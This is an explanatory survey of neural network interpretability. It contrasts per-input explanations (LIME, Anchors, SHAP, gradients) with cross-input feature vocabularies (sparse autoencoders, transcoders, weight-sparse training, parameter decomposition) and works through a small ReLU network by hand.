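# Globally consistent features and locally valid explanations of neural networks

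## What it means for an explanation to hold locally or globally

Some interpretability methods describe a neural network with a single set of features, internal units that should stand for the same thing on every input where they appear. An analyst who trusts these features can say that the network used the same one on two very different inputs. Other methods produce a separate explanation for each input, meant to be accurate only for that input or nearby ones. Accuracy is then easier to achieve, but comparing the network's behavior across inputs is harder. Researchers disagree about how much comparison an explanation has to support, partly because they use "local" and "global" to mean quite different things.

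### Networks, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of simple steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and constants. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the chain as a recursion that starts with the input a⁽⁰⁾ = x, and each layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾). The vector a⁽ˡ⁾ is the network's activation at layer l, and the last one is the output. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer.

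The nonlinear function matters because a chain of purely linear steps collapses into a single linear step, however long the chain. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network small enough to work by hand needs only two of them:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The two hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the input (0.9, 0.8), the expressions inside the ReLUs equal 0.7 and 0.1. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and f = 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. On (0.2, 0.5), both expressions equal −0.3, so both units output zero and f = 0.

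Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain blocks with the same form as the small network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the activation at one token and σ is the nonlinearity. In the small network, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₁ is (−1, 0), W₂ is (2, −1) and b₂ is zero. A language model has many such blocks, each with thousands of hidden units, and they alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens.

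The unit h₁ is easy to interpret because it is active when the two inputs together exceed one. Single neurons in large networks are often much harder to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition. Two distinct concepts must each strongly activate the neuron, and changing those activations must change the behaviour tied to each concept.

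The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, each represented by an arrow of length one at 120 degrees to the other two. If a single feature is present with strength t, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, just as it would be if no feature were present. Sharing therefore works well only when features seldom occur together. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons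 do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular arrows turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

Whatever the cause, researchers have responded by looking for directions in the space of activations instead of reading neurons one at a time. A feature is usually such a direction, and a dictionary is the set of features that researchers learn for a model, most often with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few active features. Definitions of a feature differ in how much they require. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the activations a feature and rely on further evidence to determine whether it means anything. The second definition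 is safer here because it doesn't assume that a feature has a stable meaning, which is the point in dispute.

### A region and a simple function

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the clearest definition of a local explanation. For a classifier f that outputs +1 or −1, a local explanation at the input x is a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region containing x and g_x is a simple classifier that should imitate f inside that region. Several familiar methods fit this form. Anchors draws a box around x and gives a constant answer inside it. Gradient-based methods in effect use a linear rule on a small ball around x, and LIME does something similar by fitting a simple model around each input.

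The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the explanation and the network disagree:

L(x) = Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ lies in R_x ]

Here x′ is drawn from the distribution of real data. For a network that outputs a number, the mean squared difference between g_x and f can replace the count of disagreements. The definition does not apply to some methods that practitioners call local. For example, Shapley-value methods, which divide a prediction into contributions from the input variables, specify neither a clear region nor a clear g_x, so they cannot be scored this way.

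The small network shows how the loss depends on the region. Suppose we use it as a classifier that outputs +1 when f is positive and −1 otherwise, with inputs spread evenly over the square where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1. The classifier outputs +1 at (0.9, 0.8), and the simplest explanation g_x of that output is the constant function +1. This explanation has a local loss of zero over the top right quarter of the square, where both inputs are at least 0.5. It is wrong on 5/12 of the inputs (about 42 percent) over the whole right half, and on 7/12 (about 58 percent) over the full square. The loss changes only because the region does, since g_x is the same function in all three cases.

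The definition stops being informative at the extremes. If R_x shrinks to the single point (0.9, 0.8), any function that outputs +1 there has a perfect score, whatever the network does elsewhere, but it merely repeats the network's output. If R_x grows to include every possible input, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg remark that one could simply use a g_x with low loss instead of the network. A loss figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the region. They measure that size as the local mass, the probability that a random input falls in R_x (1/4, 1/2 and 1 in the example above). They treat local mass as a property of an explanation rather than a score, because no size is obviously the right one.

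*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that, for explanations of equal complexity, the average error over neighbourhoods is at most the error over the whole input space. This is because a global explanation can be reused in each neighbourhood, and an explanation fitted to that neighbourhood alone may do better. A local method's low error is therefore not by itself evidence that the method is better, since some of the improvement comes from explaining fewer inputs at a time.

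### Three things called "global"

So far "global" has meant that an explanation covers all inputs, which is the standard use in research on explaining classifiers. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) contrasts explaining individual predictions with trying to capture a model's behaviour across the entire input space, and illustrates the difference with a loan model. An applicant's income may be enough to account for one decision but have little relevance overall if the model's outcomes depend on how several variables interact. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the network well on a region. The region is a ball of fixed radius around one input for a local explanation, and all the inputs relevant to the task for a global one. Under this definition,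 local and global explanations are the same kind of object and differ in how much of the input space they cover.

A second use of "global" concerns how much of the network an explanation covers. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to accounts of how an entire model works inside, and contrasts these with local explanations, which justify a specific output. This contrast combines the question of how much of the network an explanation covers with the question of which inputs it holds for, and the two can have different answers. Fossemò and colleagues approximate networks trained on people's recipe preferences with global rules that apply to all the relevant inputs. They query each network only as an oracle, so the rules don't describe its internals. Conversely, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw attribution graphs, which trace a language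 model's computation from the prompt through its layers to the next token, with the attention patterns held fixed, but each graph holds only for a single prompt.

A third property, cross-input consistency, is whether a unit of the explanation keeps its meaning from one input to the next. Neither kind of coverage determines this. A feature can be consistent even if it is active on only one input in a million, as long as it stands for the same thing each time. Barez and colleagues include this idea in their definition of a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. They add that it may take the surrounding sentence to tell whether "bank" refers to a financial institution or the side of a river, but the concept of a financial institution, once identified, should be the same everywhere.

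Consistency can fail even where the other two kinds of coverage look good. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. An analyst could draw a detailed graph for each prompt and still have no single feature to identify as the common cause. In practice, the researchers group related features by hand, which restores a common label but relies on human judgement about which features belong together.

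The field is divided over consistency in this sense, meaning that units keep the same meaning across inputs. A set of explanations could cover every input and every layer, and each could be accurate, but a reader couldn't combine them if the units changed meaning between inputs.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

A feature can be consistent across inputs in what activates it and in how it affects the rest of the network. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, call the second property feature-effect consistency. To measure it, they rebuild a model's activation from its features, remove one active feature, and record how the scores for every possible next token change. Repeating this over many contexts gives a set of change vectors for each feature, which would all point the same way if the feature had one steady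 effect. Few features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, come close to that.

A small change to the network shows how a unit can respond to the same condition but no longer affect the output. In f, h₁ always adds twice its activation to the output, because only a weighted sum follows it. Suppose, for this example only, that another ReLU follows, so that the output is ReLU(f). The inputs (0.9, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.1) both sum to 1.7 and give h₁ = 0.7. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output from 1.3 to 0 on the first input. It has no effect on the second, where h₂ is 1.5, because f is already negative and the output is zero with or without h₁. Deep networks apply many nonlinear steps after any given feature, so this dependence on context should be common in them. Hoang and colleagues observe the same in their own method, where removing a feature always shifts that layer's activation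 along one fixed direction, but later layers turn the shift into different changes in different contexts.

A feature with varying effects may still have a stable role. Hoang and colleagues separate value-like features, tied to fixed information such as the concept of Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying an earlier word. A copying feature that works properly performs the same operation in every prompt, so it raises the score of a different word when the earlier word is different. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters to a behaviour from showing which operation it performs. They also note that the stable part of a mechanism may lie at a more abstract level than its components, so that the algorithm persists while the units that carry it out change. Whether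 a network does "the same thing" on two inputs thus depends on the level of description.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant may want an account of only one decision. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to check an AI system, such as a safety team or a regulator. An overseer who has traced one harmful answer to an internal cause usually wants to know whether the same cause will operate on the next prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider a prompt that got past a model's refusal training. If an analyst could establish which change to the activations would have produced a refusal, that finding would hold for that run of the model. Applying it to other inputs would require further assumptions about the model's structure.

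An overseer sometimes needs to know whether the same thing happened on two inputs. The small network outputs 1.3 on both (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.95), but both hidden units are active on the first input, while on the second h₁ is 0.65 and h₂ is zero. An overseer who checks only outputs will treat the two cases as alike. Even with an accurate explanation of each case, the overseer may still need a shared name for h₁ to say what the cases have in common.

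## The case for one vocabulary across all inputs

The small network already has a vocabulary that works on every input. Its output is always 2h₁ − h₂, so anyone who knows what the two units do can work out the output for pairs of numbers nobody has tried. Some researchers hope to describe large networks in the same way.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program", with a description that doesn't depend on context. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. The volume of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, so nobody can understand the network by going through inputs.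 One option is to study only the neighbourhood of a single data point. Programmers have a better option because code is a finite description that covers every input. But they need to know what the variables stand for, since a line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Olah concludes that activations, too, must be broken into "independently understandable pieces".

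The analogy shows why such pieces would be useful, but not that they exist. Programmers choose a program's variables, but nobody designed a trained network's activations that way. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but they often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

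### What a shared vocabulary would allow

If features keep their meaning across inputs, researchers could check a feature's label once and reuse it, whereas a separate explanation for each input needs a separate check. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a feature of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. To check that label, they had a second model rate how well it matched roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers picked this feature partly because it was easy to interpret, so the result is weak evidence about typical features.

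A shared vocabulary might also let researchers look for behaviour that no test has triggered. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which concern inputs nobody has seen. A complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over". An analyst could search the list for features connected with deception, then look for inputs that activate them. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. After such a search, researchers would therefore still have to test what each feature does.

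Comparing two inputs is straightforward once the units have fixed meanings. Comparing two models also requires the same features to recur in separately trained networks, a property Olah calls universality. If features recur, each one that researchers understand helps them understand later models. Otherwise, they have to study each important model afresh, as biologists would if every species had cells with different organelles. Most of Olah's examples of recurring features come from vision models.

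Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a related case in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao compares detailed understanding to a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, whereas print statements test them one at a time. A mathematician replying to the essay asked whether the relevant data could be divided into small subsets that each have a valid explanation, even though no single explanation covers all of it. The case for a shared vocabulary doesn't rule this out, so it depends on what researchers can find.

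### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common way to look for such a vocabulary is to learn it from recorded activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet. Their sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature activations:

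fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers for feature i. Most of the results are zero, so the list is a sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ for each active feature, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

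The three arrows from the discussion of superposition, set 120 degrees apart, make a dictionary small enough to work through by hand. They are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder measures the activation along the same arrows, every constant is zero, and λ = 0.1. The activation (0.8, 0) gives readings of 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so the code is (0.8, 0, 0). The decoder returns (0.8, 0) exactly, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

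The code (1.0, 0.2, 0.2) would rebuild the same activation, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. Its penalty is higher, at 0.14, so training favours the sparser code. The penalty also makes the reconstruction with the lowest loss slightly wrong in this example. If b₁ were −0.05, the first feature's activation would fall to 0.75, the error would rise to 0.0025 and the penalty would fall to 0.075, which lowers the total to 0.0775.

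The errors are larger when features occur together. With 0.8 of the first feature and 0.6 of the second, the activation is (0.5, 0.52) and the readings are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. The code is (0.5, 0.2, 0), which is too low for both features, and the squared error is 0.13. Real dictionaries have many more dimensions in which to separate their directions. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

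### Where consistency enters as an assumption

In the decoder's formula, fᵢ(x) depends on the input but dᵢ does not. Whenever feature i is active, it contributes some amount of the same direction, and the contributions add. This relies on two separate assumptions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers as hypotheses about what is widespread in neural networks. Decomposability means that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of other features. Linearity means that features correspond to directions and that an activation containing several features is the weighted sum of their directions.

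A low training loss shows that sums of fixed directions come close to the activations, but not that the inputs activating a feature have anything in common. In the example with two features, the second lowered the encoder's value for the first from 0.8 to 0.5, so even that value can depend on which other features are present. Bricken and colleagues therefore set further conditions for a useful dictionary. People must be able to describe when a feature is active across diverse data, its effects on later layers must fit that description, and the features together must account for much of what the layer does. The effects on later layers are a fairly independent check because training doesn't use them.

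Additivity also holds only at the layer where the researchers fitted the autoencoder. Later nonlinear layers can still make a feature's effect on the output depend on context.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a network at one point, but not how the network gets from one state to the next. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, with a different target. It takes the input h of a block W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ and predicts the block's output:

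ŷ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Its features can then replace the block's hidden units. There are usually many more features than hidden units, but few are active at a time. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to the outputs of several later blocks. Because each feature has fixed input and output directions, the direct connection between two features, called a virtual weight, is the same number for every input. However, many of these connections are interference that does nothing useful.

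For the small network, the ideal transcoder has two features identical to h₁ and h₂, with output weights 2 and −1. However, matching outputs does not guarantee finding them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that different algorithms can have the same effect, as with the many ways of sorting a list, so a transcoder may learn a different mechanism from the one it replaces. Suppose the training data for the small network contained only the four corners of the square, where each input is 0 or 1. The function

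g(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁)

agrees with the network on all four. But it has a unit that measures x₁ alone, which the network lacks, and it gives 1.2 instead of 1.3 on (0.9, 0.8). A sparsity penalty would favour the original units here, since g has two active units on (1, 1) where the network has one. There is no general guarantee that the sparsest replacement is the true mechanism.

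Learning a dictionary may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons inside these blocks are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing computations directly through neurons. This removes the risk that a replacement for the blocks works by a different mechanism from the original. But sparsity means only that a few neurons suffice for a given behaviour, and the same neuron can be among those few in two cases for unrelated reasons.

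### Training networks with mostly zero weights

A more radical approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Bricken and colleagues had given up on one version of this by 2023. They had trained models with very few active neurons, which removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron is active for only one feature, the model is certain of the next token when that feature occurs and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and active for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

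Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mainly restricted the connections instead. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and add to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels.

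They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other small units that still performs the task when every other unit is frozen at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) of comparable quality. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another has a positive activation for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote, and an attention head copies that sign to the end of the string.

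The circuit for closing nested lists is better evidence that such descriptions are useful, because the researchers used it to predict failures. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

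In a 2025 post introducing the work, Gao described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Each circuit covers a whole task rather than one prompt, but that is much less than everything the model does. When Gao and colleagues checked units across all the training data, some kept their interpretation and others did not. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied a similar test to single weights. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions.

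On fresh text, 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed the test in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 percent did in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the model with the highest rate, most nonzero weights have no short description that holds across the data.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, and they expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. Deleting weights from a model after training, instead of training it to be sparse, may not simplify its circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a trained vision transformer made its circuits slightly larger.

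The method Gao and colleagues used to extract their circuits can also find circuits for behaviours the model never learned, which makes it weak evidence about behaviours the model did learn. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly replicated the main result. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95 percent accurate, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

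Some units also changed meaning when Drori removed everything outside the circuit. One was active on male names in the full model, but in the circuit its activation was close to zero on male names and negative on female names. Someone who labelled the unit from its behaviour in the circuit would have the wrong label for the full model.

Drori also searched for circuits using sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matches the first. The names in these sentences always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the gender opposite to the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time. But many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on such sentences, so they had captured the wrong rule.

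Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori also mostly removed units by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, but may have made the circuits less faithful. The finding still undermines circuit size as a measure of success. A likely cause, suggested by a parameter decomposition researcher in a comment on Drori's post, is that in a large network one can choose units to remove whose effects cancel in just the way needed to leave the right answer.

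### Splitting a finished network into components

Parameter decomposition divides the weights of an ordinary trained network into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this by arguing that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The components must sum to the original weights, and any one input should require as few of them as possible.

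The first layer of the small network has weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its weight matrix is the sum of component A, which has the first row with zeros below it, and component B, which has the second row with zeros above it. Both components are needed on the input (0.9, 0.8), and neither is needed on (0.2, 0.5). Only A is needed on (0.7, 0.95), because x₁ − x₂ is negative there and h₂ is zero whether B is present, halved or absent. The components are the same for every input, but which of them are needed varies.

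*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It keeps the top few, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and trains the components so that the output stays the same. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same goal with less computation. It builds each weight matrix from rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of the input and adds to one direction of the output. A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is on a given input, and training removes random amounts of the unimportant ones to check that the output stays the same. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

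*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes this check depend much less on chance. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. A piece with importance g may be scaled by any factor between g and 1, so an essential piece stays whole and an unimportant one can be partly or entirely removed. This guards against the cancellation that may have misled the circuit search. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as important under this rule.

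Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents present, 2.84 with random removals, and about 3 with only the important ones kept. Even the rise to 2.84 is larger than it looks, because the original model had done that well after 27 percent of its training.

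The adversarial results are mixed. When a 20-step search chose which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, the model's predictions changed by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, where zero means no change. With a 160-step search, the divergence was 25, so removing carefully chosen pieces could still wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, because a strong enough opponent can break even a faithful description by exploiting noise. It is unclear how strong an opponent a description should be able to withstand.

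VPD's subcomponents gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives, although VPD still performed better on objectives it was not trained for. VPD also applies to attention layers, where it found computations spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit how the model predicts emotions.

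A subcomponent with fixed weights can still have more than one meaning. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a single subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along its input direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. To encourage training to split such subcomponents, they penalized subcomponents that matter too often, but they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

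## Fitting a simple model around each input

Surrogate methods feed a network many altered copies of one input and fit a simple model to the outputs. The simple model has to match the network only near that input. These methods treat the network as a black box, so they do not search for internal units with fixed meanings.

The main argument for this approach is that a function too complicated to summarise as a whole can still be simple near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call this "zooming in". One of their examples is a system that translates English into Portuguese. No short rule describes everything it does, but the English words "this", "is" and "question" were enough to explain why one translation contained "Esta". The Portuguese word for "question" is feminine, and the word for "this" has to agree with it.

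The person affected by a decision also tends to ask about that decision. A doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu wants to know which of the patient's symptoms contributed to the prediction. An accurate summary of the software's overall behaviour might not help, because variables that matter overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

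Fitting a surrogate also requires no access to weights or activations. Someone who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the outputs can still fit one. They can also use the same procedure to compare a neural network with a different kind of model. The explanation can use units that people understand, such as words or patches of an image, even if the network's neurons are polysemantic.

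### How LIME works

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from the 2016 paper. Researchers who study surrogates call the words, patches or table columns of an input its "features". Here they are called "input variables" to distinguish them from the learned features of a dictionary.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "This movie is not bad" a high probability of being positive. LIME represents the review as x′ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with a one for each word. It makes altered copies by randomly turning some of the ones into zeros, so (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) stands for "This movie bad", and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the ones and zeros, using only a few of the words and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each coefficient estimates how much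 a word's presence adds to the probability of a positive label, for texts close to this one.

In symbols, the explanation of f at the input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the network's output for the class in question, G is a family of simple models, and Ω(g) measures how complex the model g is. L is the weighted error over the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

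Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros for a copy, and z is the text or image it stands for. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for models with at most K words and to infinity for larger ones. Finding the exact minimum is then impractical, so they choose the K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients of those words by least squares.

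"Why Should I Trust You?" tests LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words on any review, so the words each model used were known. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them on average. A deep network's prediction may not depend on so few features. If the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input x, no sparse linear model will fit it well there, although the error on the samples should then be large enough for the user to notice the poor fit.

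### The width is part of the explanation

The small network from the earlier sections, f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how much depends on σ. With x₂ fixed at 0.8, its outputs around x₁ = 0.9 are:

| x₁ | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.50 |

A line fitted to the samples at x₁ = 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 has a slope of 1, while a line fitted to those at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 has a slope of 1.25. The second fit mixes two slopes because its samples lie on both sides of a boundary at x₁ = 0.8, below which the second hidden unit is zero and the true slope is 2.

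The first number is right for someone who might change x₁ by a few hundredths, and the second is a better guide for someone who might change it by 0.2 in either direction. In LIME, the kernel width σ sets this range. With all five samples, σ = 0.1 gives a slope of 1.07 and σ = 0.3 gives 1.23. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing σ.

Researchers often use the software's default width. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the official implementation of LIME with its default of 0.75. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) note that a good width is especially hard to choose when there are many input variables. They also cite a theoretical result that changing one of LIME's parameters can make the coefficient of an important variable become zero, even if the model being explained is linear.

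LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. Later versions reduce this variation with clustered samples, statistical tests or Bayesian regression. But the slope in the five-sample example above depends on σ even though those samples involve no randomness.

### Anchors, SHAP and gradients

Other local methods use a different region, a different kind of function or a different measure of error. Anchors, whose function is only a constant, puts its effort into the region. It looks for a rule A such that the prediction almost never changes as long as the rule holds:

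Pr[ f(z) = f(x) given that A holds for z ] ≥ τ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Among the rules that meet this threshold, the method selects the one with the largest coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the text contains both "not" and "bad". In the earlier example of the small network used as a classifier, a rule covering the top right quarter of the square would meet the threshold, but one covering the whole right half would not.

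An explicit region seems to help readers know when an explanation applies. In one study, 26 students saw explanations and then predicted what a model would do on new cases, answering only when they were very confident. On a model that predicts incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they answered, compared with 68 percent of the time for those who had seen one LIME explanation. But they answered on only 43 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent. Anchors didn't always lead to better predictions. On the income model, students who had seen two explanations did slightly better with LIME, and on a model that predicts whether released prisoners are arrested again, one explanation of either kind led to about 98 percent accuracy. Anchors can also be very narrow. For a neural network trained on the re-arrest data, the average anchor covered 1.1 percent of the test cases.

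SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It divides a prediction among the input variables with a formula from game theory:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of variables, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out variable i, and v(S) is the network's average output when the variables in S keep their values and the others vary. The formula is equivalent to adding the variables one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in v when variable i is added.

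Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, absent variables get a contribution of zero, and a variable whose effect is larger in one model than in another never gets a smaller contribution in the first model. They call the last property consistency, but it compares two models on one input, so it is unrelated to consistency across inputs.

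They also show that LIME's regression gives exactly these values if Ω is zero and a copy that keeps k of the M variables has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from M. With four variables, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for copies that keep one, two and three of them. A copy with only one original variable left thus counts as much as a copy with three. The method explains a single prediction, but its samples are not a neighbourhood in the ordinary sense.

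Gradient methods use the slope of the network itself. The plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at x. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points around x. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line from a reference input to x, then multiplies each variable's average by the change in that variable.

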